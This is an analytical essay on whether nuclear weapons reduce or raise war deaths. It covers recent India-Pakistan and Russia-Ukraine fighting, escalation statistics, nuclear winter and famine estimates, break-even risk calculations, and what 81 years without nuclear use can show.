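The case that nuclear weapons encouraged the violence depends on which attack is meant. If Pakistan's army backed the gunmen at Pahalgam, as India alleges, the attack fits Kapur's account, as Kargil does. Yusuf and Zeb object that India offered no evidence of the army's involvement. India's missile strikes fit the paradox more directly, since its leaders evidently believed they could hit Pakistan without provoking a nuclear reply. They were also under strong pressure at home, and President Trump had said that the two countries would work it out "one way or the other".

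Nuclear danger probably helped to limit the fighting too, but much of its effect came through American diplomacy. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said after the first strikes that the war was none of America's business. The administration changed its mind when it received what officials called "alarming intelligence", whose content they have not disclosed, and it soon negotiated the ceasefire. If the two governments can stop fighting only when an outside power steps in, this limit will fail whenever that power is slow, distracted or mistrusted.

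### More force and fewer nuclear signals

Yusuf and Zeb argue that most of what people call nuclear signalling in South Asia is "noise". India and Pakistan do not keep their nuclear weapons ready to use, so either would have to take several preparatory steps to make a nuclear threat credible. They found no public evidence that Pakistan began those steps in any of the five crises. Pakistan tested three types of nuclear-capable missile within four days in May 2002, but it did so mainly to get the United States to restrain India. After that, provocative references to nuclear weapons became rarer with each crisis.

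The article in South Asian Voices agrees that nuclear signalling was muted in 2025, but argues that the real danger was how quickly the conventional conflict escalated. It blames "overconfidence in limited-war strategies" and says the crisis pushed both countries alarmingly close to miscalculation. The Modern War Institute article treats the crisis as further confirmation of the paradox.

These accounts differ more over what the drop in nuclear threats means than over the facts. Yusuf and Zeb also describe increasing use of force since 2016 and expect future crises to be more dangerous. Fewer nuclear threats might mean that each side has learned the other's limits. But they might also leave each side guessing at those limits, because in nine years India has moved from raids near the Line of Control to strikes on air bases, crossing several supposed limits without a nuclear reply. India now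 says that it will treat any terrorist attack as grounds for war.

The lack of visible preparations is good evidence that Pakistan was not close to a deliberate nuclear strike in these five crises. It is weaker evidence about the next crisis, because either side could start with the kind of attack that ended the last one. The five cases also leave out Kargil, which produced the most serious allegation of nuclear preparations.

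### Russia's war on Ukraine

Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the war has been limited in where it is fought and who fights it, but not in how many people it kills. Meduza's *At least 720,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine by fall 2026* (2026), a joint analysis with the Russian outlet Mediazona, is their first estimate to include missing soldiers. It draws mainly on a database that hackers took from Russia's statistics agency in early November 2026. The estimate is more than 490,000 dead by the end of September if it excludes missing soldiers whose deaths nobody has registered.

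Other figures for Russian losses are lower because they cover less. By late August, Mediazona and the BBC's Russian service had identified 242,747 of the dead by name (Basmat, 2026, *Over 242,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine identified by media investigation*). That is a minimum because it depends on obituaries, relatives' posts and other public records. *Russian Blood and Treasure*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, put Russian battlefield deaths at up to 450,000 by June 2026.

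Ukrainian losses are harder to establish. President Zelensky says about 50,000 soldiers have been killed, while CSIS estimates 125,000 to 150,000, according to NV's *Ratio of Russian to Ukrainian losses at nearly 8-to-1, CSIS says*. The CSIS range may be too low. Meduza's *Russia’s military losses in Ukraine surpass any major power since WWII* (2026) compared an earlier CSIS range of 100,000 to 140,000 with the names collected by the UALosses project, which in January 2026 listed 87,000 Ukrainians killed and 85,900 missing. The earlier range was plausible only if about half of the missing were alive and the lists already included everyone else who had died.

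Together these estimates imply between about 600,000 and 900,000 military deaths. Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2026), a United Nations news report, also records almost 18,000 civilian deaths in Ukraine. The military toll alone is at least six times the average for interstate wars between 1946 and 2003, and the upper estimate is close to the roughly 910,000 battle deaths the Correlates of War project records for the Korean War.

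Several limits have nevertheless held. No NATO government has openly sent its troops to fight Russia, Russia has not openly bombed the bases in Poland and Romania through which Ukraine gets its weapons, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon. Western governments abandoned other limits one at a time. They refused to supply tanks, long-range missiles and fighter aircraft, then supplied all three, and in 2024 they allowed Ukraine to fire some of those missiles into Russia. That August, Ukrainian troops seized part of Russia's Kursk region, even though Russia has thousands of nuclear weapons and Ukraine has none.

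Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats over Ukraine were far more explicit than those India or Pakistan made in 2025. He put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert three days after the invasion of Ukraine began, and in September 2022 he said that Russia would use all the means at its disposal and that this was not a bluff. American officials took the risk of Russian nuclear use seriously that autumn. Russia later moved nuclear weapons to Belarus, and in November 2024 it widened its conditions for possible nuclear use to include an attack by a non-nuclear state backed by a nuclear power. The Modern War Institute article interprets such signals as attempts to deter the United States from deeper involvement.

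Russia's nuclear weapons seem to have deterred the United States from sending troops to Ukraine. Soon after the invasion began, President Biden said that a direct conflict between NATO and Russia would mean a third world war. He had already ruled out sending troops before the invasion, so Russian leaders had good reason to expect to face Ukraine's army alone, which must have made invading look less dangerous. They also expected to win quickly, which encouraged them further. The United States might have stayed out of a war with a non-nuclear Russia as well, but that decision would have been much easier to reverse.

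Nuclear weapons also restrained Russia, whose most obvious way to stop Western arms deliveries was to attack them on NATO territory. In this war, nuclear weapons probably both encouraged the invasion and kept the fighting inside the region. That limited the number of countries fighting but did little for Ukrainians and Russians. Comparisons of pairs of nuclear-armed states exclude this war because only Russia has nuclear weapons, not Ukraine.

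Clauset and colleagues suggest that the West may have prevented a dramatic Russian response by increasing its aid slowly. Critics of that policy reply that slow deliveries gave Russia time to adapt and prolonged the war. Both could be right, in which case Western governments reduced the risk of nuclear war but made the conventional war longer.

The fighting in Ukraine was still intensifying in its fifth year. *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* (Rushton, 2026) reports that Russian forces suffered their highest monthly losses of the war in October 2026, shortly before American, Ukrainian and Russian negotiators met in Abu Dhabi. *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, 2026) counts 2,957 civilians killed from January to October 2026, compared with 2,127 in the same months of 2025 and 1,805 in 2024.

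### Whether proxy wars grew deadlier

If nuclear weapons made direct war between the superpowers too dangerous, the two might have fought harder through proxy wars. In a proxy war, an outside power supplies money, arms or training to one side of a conflict instead of fighting its rival openly. Atwell and Logan found that nuclear-armed rivals engage in more proxy conflict. Their finding is about how often these wars happen, so the claim that they also became deadlier needs separate evidence.

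Clauset and colleagues give two examples. In Afghanistan, the Soviet Union supported the government while the United States armed and trained the rebels, and about 30,000 people died in battle each year. After Soviet troops left and outside support declined, the toll fell to about 5,000 a year. In Greece, a country of 7.4 million people, the civil war of 1946–49 drew extensive foreign support and killed 154,000 people in battle, compared with 684 in the median civil war after 1945.

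The proposed mechanism is reasonable. Most civil wars run short of recruits, weapons and money as they grow, and a foreign sponsor can replace at least the weapons and money. But Clauset and colleagues raise this only as a possibility and do not test it by comparing wars with and without sponsors. Their figures for Afghanistan are also inconsistent. Their total of just under a million battle deaths for 1979–92 is nearly three times the sum of their yearly rates.

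Neither case is strong evidence about the effect of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb until the last weeks of the Greek war, so mutual nuclear deterrence can't explain the sponsors' behaviour there. The Spanish Civil War had German, Italian and Soviet sponsors and killed hundreds of thousands of people before anyone had the bomb. Sponsors probably make civil wars deadlier, but showing that nuclear weapons made proxy wars deadlier would require comparing sponsored wars before and after 1945, or wars sponsored by rivals with and without the bomb.

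### Whether limited wars stay limited

Leaders who start a limited war are betting that it will not grow much. Clauset and colleagues measured how often wars do grow, using yearly battle deaths for conflicts between 1946 and 2008 from the Peace Research Institute Oslo. For each pair of consecutive years they calculated an escalation factor,

λₜ = xₜ₊₁ / xₜ,

where xₜ is the number of battle deaths in year *t*. A factor of 2 means that deaths doubled, and a factor of 0.5 means that they halved. The United Nations counts for Ukraine cover civilians and only ten months of each year, but they illustrate the calculation. The factor was about 1.2 from 2024 to 2025 and about 1.4 from 2025 to 2026.

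The civil wars supplied 1,415 factors by which the toll changed from one year to the next. In 44 percent of cases the toll did not change, partly because the data set often divides a war's total evenly over its years. The remaining factors have a symmetric, heavy-tailed distribution, with steep rises about as common as steep falls. Clauset and colleagues estimate that each further year of war carries a 10 percent risk of the yearly toll roughly doubling and a 1 percent risk of it rising about tenfold or more. If these risks were the same every year and independent of each other, a five-year war would have about a 34 percent chance of at least one doubling and a 4 percent chance of at least one tenfold rise.

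A civil war that kills more than about 500 people a year tends to become less intense the next year. Clauset and colleagues found no such tendency in interstate wars, where the death toll remained about as likely to rise as to fall, however high it already was. They call this a persistent risk of escalation.

To check whether escalation could explain the largest wars, the researchers simulated interstate wars with and without it. When each war's yearly toll stayed at its first-year level, the model produced no wars as large as the biggest real ones. When the yearly toll could rise or fall by factors drawn from the civil-war data, the model produced slightly too few very large wars. Drawing two factors for every year gave a close match, which may mean that escalation is faster in wars between states than in civil wars. The close match is only limited evidence, because the researchers also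 set the opening toll at 20 times that of a civil war to reflect the larger scale of interstate fighting. But the simulations without escalation clearly failed, so very large wars probably become large by escalating.

The data contain only 22 interstate wars, of which 18 lasted long enough to yield a factor. Those 18 wars yielded 97 factors in total, too few to establish the shape of the distribution independently. The analysis showed only that these factors were statistically indistinguishable from those of civil wars.

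There is almost no data on escalation in wars between two nuclear-armed states. Clauset and colleagues do not sort their 22 wars by who had nuclear weapons, but at most two were between such states, the Sino-Soviet clashes and the fighting between India and Pakistan around Kargil. The Sino-Soviet clashes all took place in 1969, so they yield no year-to-year factor. These data cannot show whether fear of nuclear war slows escalation between nuclear-armed states more than it does in other wars, or whether it fails after the first few steps.

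Yearly totals are also too coarse to show escalation within a war as short as the one India and Pakistan fought in 2025. A data set of this type would record those four days as one small number and would not show that the two sides went from missile strikes on the first night to attacks on each other's air bases within the week.

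## How nuclear weapons raised the largest possible death toll

A nuclear war could kill more people in four days than the Second World War did in six years, because a nuclear bomb releases far more energy than a conventional one and can reach its target within minutes. India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025 but did not use their nuclear weapons.

The Hiroshima bomb released as much energy as about 15,000 tons of TNT. According to Our World in Data's *Nuclear weapons*, the largest bomb ever detonated, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, had a yield of about 50 million tons of TNT, more than 3,000 times as much. The Allies dropped about 3.4 million tons of bombs during the entire Second World War.

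Deaths rise more slowly than yield, because much of a very large bomb's energy goes into ground that a smaller bomb would also have flattened. The distance at which the blast has a given strength grows with the cube root of the yield, so the area destroyed grows with the yield to the power ⅔. A bomb a thousand times as powerful as Hiroshima's therefore destroys about a hundred times the area, and ten 100-kiloton warheads destroy about twice the area that one one-megaton bomb does. Replacing large bombs with a greater number of small ones can thus lower an arsenal's total yield without making it less deadly.

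Delivery also became much faster. In 1961, American bombers on alert needed between 15 minutes and two hours to take off, and then hours more to reach their targets. A missile can fly between Russia and the United States in about half an hour, and Scouras notes that warheads on alert can be launched within minutes of a president's order.

The Second World War killed some 50 million people in 72 months, or about 700,000 a month. Governments had time to see how the war was going, and to negotiate, change sides or surrender. In an American planning study of 1958, retaliation against the Soviet Union, China and their allies would have killed 71 million people at once and 196 million within 30 days. At the average pace of the Second World War, 196 million deaths would have taken more than 23 years.

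A nuclear war could still stop after one or a few explosions. President Nixon ordered smaller attack options in 1974 for that reason, but the options planners produced still required large numbers of weapons into the 1980s.

### From planning figures to famine

Burr (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, collected the American government's declassified estimates of deaths in a nuclear war. In the scenario of a 1958 study, a Soviet attack with 553 weapons killed 50 million of 179 million Americans. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected a full American attack to kill 108 million Soviet citizens, half the population, and about 80 million if only the forces on alert took part. Including Chinese deaths, the total for the full attack was 212 million. Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon consultant, later disclosed that the Joint Chiefs had given the White House a much higher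 estimate in 1961, about 600 million deaths, but Burr has not been able to trace the document.

The estimated American death toll in a nuclear war rose as the Soviet arsenal grew. A 1967 report estimated that a Soviet surprise attack could have killed 48 million Americans in 1964 and could kill 91 million by 1968. At least some such estimates were too low even for the wars they described. A 1969 study counted deaths from blast but not from radiation or mass fires, and acknowledged that its totals were therefore too small.

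None of these figures includes famine. In 1983 scientists including the astronomer Carl Sagan proposed that smoke from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where no rain would wash it out. It would spread around the world, block sunlight and ruin harvests. They called this nuclear winter. The smoke would also damage the ozone layer, which screens out ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) cites simulations in which a large war destroys up to about 75 percent of the world's ozone.

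In 2022, Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues estimated the famine that a nuclear war could cause. They put six different amounts of soot into a climate model, fed the resulting temperature, rainfall and sunlight into models of crops and fisheries, and added up the calories left in each country. Three of the six amounts show the range of results.

| War | Soot in the stratosphere | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
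|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies, Russia and China, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last column depends on what people do as well as on the weather. Xia and colleagues assumed that international food trade stops and that people eat half the grain now fed to livestock. They allotted as many people as possible a survival ration of 1,911 calories a day and counted everyone else as starving. Under the most generous assumptions, with food shared equally worldwide, people eating all the feed grain and households wasting no food, everyone would have enough even in the 47-million-tonne case. The 2.5 billion deaths in that row would therefore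 result partly from hoarding.

Real governments would probably do something between ending all trade and sharing all their food. Sharing would help much less in the largest war, which would cut calories from the main crops by about 90 percent. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* describes work on foods that could make up for lost harvests, but pilot field trials under simulated nuclear-winter conditions have not yet been done.

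### The dispute over soot and fire

Scientists on both sides of the nuclear winter debate largely agree about what a given amount of soot would do in the stratosphere, but disagree about how much would get there. Alan Robock and colleagues made the modern case for a severe effect in their 2007 paper *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*. They found that 100 Hiroshima-size bombs on subtropical cities would cool the world and reduce rainfall for years. They argued that modern cities contain a lot of flammable material and that strong sunlight would heat the smoke and lift it higher.

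In 2018, a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires themselves in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*. The simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather soon removed it. None of the simulations led to a nuclear winter. When the team instead started with 5 million tonnes of soot in the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere, its climate model gave results similar to those of earlier studies.

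Robock and colleagues objected that the Los Alamos simulation gave the fires too little fuel and too much wind, covered too short a time, and left out the heat that forming clouds release, which helps smoke rise. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos team reported new runs with a range of fuel loads. The team defended the short simulation on the grounds that most of the soot that can reach the upper atmosphere does so early, but agreed that the effect of clouds needed more research. It also agreed that it had not simulated a firestorm, in which many fires merge and draw in powerful winds from all sides, but argued that firestorms are unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because so much of those cities is concrete.

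*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, a study from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, shows that the effects depend heavily on how much fuel burns. If the fires burned 1 gram of material per square centimetre, the soot washed out quickly and the climate barely changed. If they burned 16 grams and behaved like large past urban firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The soot reduced sunlight for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier simulations.

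These tests concern 100 small bombs in South Asia, so they don't show that a war between Russia and the United States would be equally mild. In *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025) simulated such a war with only 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot, about a tenth of the usual assumption. In the weaker cases the world warmed briefly in the first summer, then cooled. Six to fifteen years after the war, the average surface temperature was still about 0.2°C below normal with 12 million tonnes and 0.6°C below with 24 million. Doubling the soot more than tripled the lasting cooling, because a thicker cloud absorbs more heat and more of its soot rises too high for rain to wash out.

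Congress requested the National Academies' independent review, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee did no modelling of its own, and its assignment excluded radioactive fallout. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as Xia and colleagues' largest war, partly because it assumes that each country would hold back half its stockpile. The committee found that researchers know little about how much fuel modern cities contain, how it would burn and how high the smoke would rise. It also warned that uncertainty compounds at each step from the explosion to the harvest, and it gave no death toll.

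Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that university scientists generally expect severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories doubt it. He attributes much of that doubt to the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons. That interest is a good reason to want independent checks, but it isn't evidence of how much fuel there is in Karachi or Chicago. The Livermore study also found cooling when the fires had enough fuel, which we would not expect if institutional interest alone explained the disagreement. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

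For now, the evidence that a large nuclear war would directly kill hundreds of millions of people is much stronger than the evidence that billions would starve. But even a one-in-ten chance that 5 billion people would starve would add 500 million expected deaths, more than the 360 million killed directly in the largest war that Xia and colleagues modeled.

### A global catastrophe but probably not extinction

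Scouras argues that nuclear war could kill billions and set civilisation back centuries, but that there is "no credible scenario" in which nobody survives to repopulate the earth. He recounts successive fears of extinction. In 1942 physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it was virtually impossible. In Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), fallout kills everyone, but real fallout proved to be limited in extent and duration. People feared the loss of the ozone layer in the 1970s and early 1980s, and nuclear winter after 1983.

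Xia and colleagues' results support Scouras on this point. Even in their worst case, there would be enough food for more than a billion people, and Australia could still feed itself because its wheat harvest would hold up. Our World in Data, however, considers it unclear whether humanity would survive a full-scale war.

Scouras is probably right about the known effects. His argument is weaker where it assumes that scientists now know them all. He himself describes how a 1962 test unexpectedly produced a huge electromagnetic pulse and gradually destroyed satellites, and nobody proposed nuclear winter until 38 years after Hiroshima. The famine models also don't cover what would happen to the survivors if governments, medicine and industry collapsed.

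### Why a terrible outcome deters

Deterrence relies on fear of the outcome, so it weakens as the possible death toll falls. In the limited-attack game, the challenger attacked only when the chance of nuclear war was below 0.4 percent. If its loss from a nuclear war were 100 instead of 1,000, it would attack at any chance below about 3.8 percent, a threshold nearly ten times as high.

However, a higher possible death toll does not necessarily make deterrence much stronger. Leaders care mainly about losses to their own country and its allies, but most of the people who starve in the largest war that Xia and colleagues modeled live in countries that took no part in it. Their deaths raise the toll but do little to deter anyone. Once an attacker expects to lose its main cities, the threat of further destruction also adds less and less to deterrence.

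*Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2023) describes how fear of nuclear winter could make war more or less likely. If both sides feared it, a large war would probably become less likely. But each might then expect the other to stop before a small nuclear war grew, and so worry less about starting one. If only one side feared it, that side's threat to retaliate would be harder to believe. The Soviet government publicly accepted nuclear winter in the 1980s and used it to criticise American policy, but there is no record that it changed its nuclear plans. Scouras and colleagues think the disadvantage of being the only side that fears nuclear winter helps explain why American strategy ignores the subject.

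In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn took the logic of deterrence to its limit by imagining a doomsday machine, a computer wired to enough nuclear bombs to destroy the earth. The computer would set off the bombs automatically if anyone attacked the United States, and nobody could stop it. According to Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), Kahn meant to dramatise how foolish it was to assume that any nuclear war must be total.

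According to a Hudson Institute paper, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, hard to set off by accident, and controllable. The doomsday machine could in principle have the first five qualities. Every real nuclear threat also has the problem that a leader must decide to retaliate after deterrence has already failed, and the machine removes that decision. In a passage reproduced in Quotewise's *Herman Kahn*, Kahn nevertheless called it "totally unsatisfactory" because a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically".

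Kahn's objection to a doomsday machine is about expected deaths as well as control. A machine that would kill all 8 billion people would have to make war a twentieth as likely as an arsenal that would kill 400 million, to keep expected deaths the same. That comparison doesn't count the generations who would never be born. A country that tried only to make deterrence as strong as possible would build the machine, so a sensible policy must also limit the damage if deterrence fails.

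Conversely, cutting existing arsenals could make a nuclear war less deadly but more likely. Scouras adds that analysts often do not know which effect would be larger. A cut that halved the deaths in a nuclear war would still raise expected deaths if it more than doubled the chance of war. The effect on that chance depends on which weapons are removed. Removing missiles that an enemy could easily destroy might make war less likely, while removing submarines could tempt an enemy to strike first.

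The trade-off is also weaker for accidental war. A smaller arsenal makes such a war less deadly without necessarily making it more likely, because false alarms and unauthorised launches do not result from a leader weighing the costs and deciding to attack. Scouras favours slow, measured reductions that keep the United States level with its largest rival.

### A break-even calculation

The figures in this calculation are assumptions, chosen to show what determines how much nuclear risk would be worth accepting in exchange for fewer great-power wars.

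Suppose that without nuclear weapons, a great-power war that killed 30 million people would have a 2 percent chance of starting each year, or about two such wars a century, as in the twentieth. If nuclear weapons prevented all of these wars, they would save an average of 0.02 × 30 million = 600,000 lives a year. A nuclear war that killed 2 billion people would cancel this benefit if its annual probability were 600,000 ÷ 2 billion, or 0.03 percent. If it killed 100 million, the break-even probability would be 0.6 percent.

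Over eighty years, the chance of at least one nuclear war is about 2 percent if the annual probability is 0.03 percent, and about 38 percent if it is 0.6 percent.

More generally, the break-even probability is

p = e × w × D / N,

where *w* is the annual probability of a great-power war without nuclear weapons, *D* is the number of people it would kill, *e* is the share of such wars that nuclear weapons prevent, and *N* is the number of people a nuclear war would kill.

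| Assumptions about great-power war | Expected lives saved per year | Break-even if nuclear war kills 100 million | If it kills 400 million | If it kills 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year, 30 million deaths, all prevented | 600,000 | 0.6% | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| 2% a year, 30 million deaths, half prevented | 300,000 | 0.3% | 0.075% | 0.015% |
| 2% a year, 100 million deaths, all prevented | 2,000,000 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
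| 0.2% a year, 30 million deaths, half prevented | 30,000 | 0.03% | 0.0075% | 0.0015% |

The table's last row is close to John Mueller's view, since a 0.2 percent annual chance of a great-power war amounts to about 10 percent over fifty years. Someone who shares that view should accept very little nuclear risk, while someone who expects another world war to kill 100 million people could reasonably accept much more. The highest break-even figure in the table is more than a thousand times the lowest.

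Limited wars fought under nuclear threat hardly change the result. If nuclear weapons made possible one additional war every 25 years that killed 750,000 people, roughly the military toll in Ukraine so far, those wars would kill an average of 30,000 people a year. In the first row, the number of lives saved each year would fall from 600,000 to 570,000.

Partial deterrence is worse than the table suggests, because the wars it fails to prevent are now between nuclear-armed states. If *r* is the chance that one of them becomes nuclear, these wars alone cancel the benefit when

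r = e × D / [(1 − e) × N].

This calculation assumes that a conventional war would kill 30 million people and a nuclear war 2 billion. If nuclear weapons prevented half of all wars, they would reduce expected deaths only if fewer than about 1.5 percent of the remaining wars became nuclear. If they prevented nine wars in ten, the limit would be about 13.5 percent. These limits do not account for nuclear wars started by accident or false alarm in peacetime.

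Expected deaths are also an incomplete measure. By this measure, one war that kills 2 billion people is equal to about 67 wars that kill 30 million each, but societies recovered from the world wars and might not recover from the larger catastrophe. However, the calculation includes no nuclear risk for a world without nuclear weapons. Countries would still know how to make them, and a great-power war could start a race to rebuild them.

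## What a quiet record can and cannot show

By August 2026, 81 years had passed since anyone used a nuclear weapon in war. Many people take this as a sign that the danger is small. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely 81 years without nuclear use would be if the danger were large.

Suppose the annual probability of nuclear use is *p*, the same every year, and that one year has no effect on the next. The chance of *n* years without nuclear use is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 percent, the chance of 81 years without nuclear use is 0.99⁸¹, or 44 percent. If *p* is 0.1 percent, the chance is 92 percent.

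Someone who first thought these two values of *p* were equally likely should now favour the lower one by about two to one, since 92 is about twice 44. Eight decades of observation therefore provide only weak evidence. The quiet would have to last about 331 years in total, until 2276, for the odds to reach twenty to one.

The record is much more useful for rejecting high estimates of the annual risk of nuclear use than for choosing among low ones. If the risk were 10 percent a year, the chance of 81 years without nuclear use would be only about 0.02 percent. That chance would be 92 percent at an annual risk of 0.1 percent and 99 percent at 0.01 percent, so the record is almost useless for telling those two risks apart.

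### Estimating a risk from zero events

A common way to summarise such a record is to find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with it. By the usual 5 percent standard, this is the value of *p* at which 81 quiet years would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

(1 − p)⁸¹ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 0.036.

The upper bound is therefore about 3.6 percent a year. A common statistical shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of quiet years and here gives 3.7 percent. The bound marks the annual risk above which the quiet record would start to be surprising, and it is not an estimate of the risk itself.

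An estimate requires an added assumption about how likely each value of *p* was before the record began. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed that every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely. Under his rule, the chance of an event in the next year, after *n* years with *s* events, is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no events in 81 years, that is 1/83, or 1.2 percent.

Laplace's assumption is hard to defend here, because before any years have passed it puts the chance of nuclear use in the next year at one half. A common alternative, due to Harold Jeffreys, gives more weight to values near 0 and 1 and gives an estimate of 0.5/82, or 0.6 percent. But the count leaves out 1945, the one year in which a country used nuclear weapons. Including it makes one event in 82 years, and Laplace's rule then gives 2/84, or 2.4 percent. These choices alone change the estimate by a factor of four.

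Small annual probabilities also compound over the years ahead.

| Annual probability | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of nuclear use within 25 years | Chance of nuclear use within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 22% | 63% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 60% | 97% |

All four rows are compatible with the record by the usual standard, but the chance of nuclear use in the next century that they imply ranges from 1 percent to 97 percent.

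The risk of nuclear war has surely varied from year to year, so the quiet record limits only our estimate of the total risk over the whole period. If the chance of nuclear war had been one in three in 1962 and 0.1 percent in each of the other 80 years, a quiet record would still have been 62 percent likely. The record is therefore poor evidence that no single year was extremely dangerous.

### Two worlds

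The calculations so far cover only how often nuclear weapons might be used. The danger also depends on how many people would die, which a quiet record cannot show. Two hypothetical worlds illustrate why this matters.

In the conventional world, nobody has nuclear weapons, and a great-power war that kills 30 million people has a 2 percent chance of starting each year, as in the break-even calculation. In the nuclear world, deterrence prevents all such wars, but a nuclear war that kills 2 billion people has a 0.1 percent chance of starting each year.

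Expected deaths in the conventional world are still 600,000 a year. In the nuclear world they are 0.001 × 2 billion, or 2 million a year, more than three times as many. But the nuclear world is also about 4.7 times as likely to have 81 quiet years. The chance is 92.2 percent (0.999⁸¹), compared with 19.5 percent (0.98⁸¹) in the conventional world.

People who judged the two worlds by their records would usually prefer the wrong one. In four out of five histories, the conventional world would have at least one great war in 81 years, and its inhabitants would know from experience how deadly such wars are. The inhabitants of the nuclear world would usually have no deaths to count, even though the true average would be 2 million a year.

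The quiet can even be a reason to expect more deaths. Suppose someone doesn't know which of the two worlds this is and initially gives them equal chances. Their estimate of deaths is the average of 600,000 and 2 million a year, or 1.3 million. After 81 quiet years, the chance that this is the nuclear world has risen to 83 percent, and the estimate to nearly 1.8 million a year.

That result depends on considering only two worlds, one with frequent smaller wars and one with rare enormous wars. It changes when we add the other two combinations, rare smaller wars and frequent enormous wars.

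| Assumed world | Annual chance of war | Deaths per war | Expected deaths per year | Chance of 81 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2% | 30 million | 600,000 | 19.5% |
| Nuclear | 0.1% | 2 billion | 2 million | 92.2% |
| Safe | 0.1% | 30 million | 30,000 | 92.2% |
| Reckless | 2% | 2 billion | 40 million | 19.5% |

If all four worlds are equally likely at the start, 81 quiet years reduce expected deaths from 10.7 million a year to 4.4 million, mainly because they make the reckless world less likely. A long calm therefore makes the outlook worse only for someone who already thinks that deadlier wars are rarer. Believers in deterrence do, since they think nuclear war is rare because it would be so terrible. The quiet should reassure them less than it reassures someone who sees no connection between how deadly wars are and how often they happen.

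In the table, the safe world and the nuclear world have exactly the same chance of 81 quiet years, but expected deaths are 67 times as high in the nuclear world. We therefore can't use a quiet record to tell the two apart, only evidence about weapons, cities and harvests.

The example also simplifies by assuming that nuclear weapons prevent every conventional war between great powers and that every nuclear war kills 2 billion people. The 0.1 percent probability is an assumption too. It is a little over three times the break-even probability of 0.03 percent, and at 0.01 percent the nuclear world would be better. The 81 quiet years fit 0.01 percent slightly better than 0.1 percent, so they cannot rule out the lower figure.

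### Two thousand years of war deaths

One response to a short record is to use a longer one. Pasquale Cirillo, a statistician, and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, whose book *The Black Swan* is about rare events with large effects, did this in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015). They collected data on 565 conflicts that each killed more than 3,000 people, from Boudicca's revolt against the Romans in AD 60 to the war against the Islamic State. They counted civilian as well as military deaths and included some mass killings by governments, such as those under Stalin and Mao.

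Data this old are rough. Estimates of the deaths in the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China run from 8 million to 36 million, and some of the apparent loss may only mean that there were fewer officials left to count taxpayers. Historians also group wars differently. In *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, a later chapter on the same data, Cirillo and Taleb note that the Mongol invasions could be counted as anywhere from 12 to 55 separate conflicts. To test the effect of such problems, they recalculated their results 100,000 times with up to a tenth of the larger conflicts removed at random. The main finding about the tail held in more than 99 percent of these runs.

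They analysed the death tolls both as recorded and rescaled to the 2015 world population. Rescaling raises the middle estimate for the An Lushan rebellion from 13 million to about 390 million.

#### A tail with an upper limit

Cirillo and Taleb fitted a curve called a generalised Pareto distribution to the larger conflicts. Given that a conflict's death toll exceeds a threshold *L*, the chance that it exceeds *L* by more than *w* is

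(1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. For the rescaled data above a threshold of 145,000 deaths, they estimated ξ at about 1.59. Far out in such a tail, conflicts above any given size are only about four times as common as those above ten times that size. Each tenfold step up in size therefore adds more than twice as many expected deaths as the step before it. If there were no upper limit on size, the average death toll would be infinite.

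They can't go on forever, because no war can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb set the upper limit *H* at 7.2 billion, the world population when they wrote. Standard methods for heavy tails work best when there is no limit, so they first stretched the scale with the transformation

φ(Y) = L − H log[(H − Y)/(H − L)],

where *Y* is a conflict's death toll. Wars of the sizes on record hardly move. A toll of 73 million, their figure for the Second World War, becomes 73.4 million. A toll of 3.6 billion becomes about 5 billion, and a toll of 7.2 billion becomes infinite. They fitted the curve on the stretched scale and then converted the result back.

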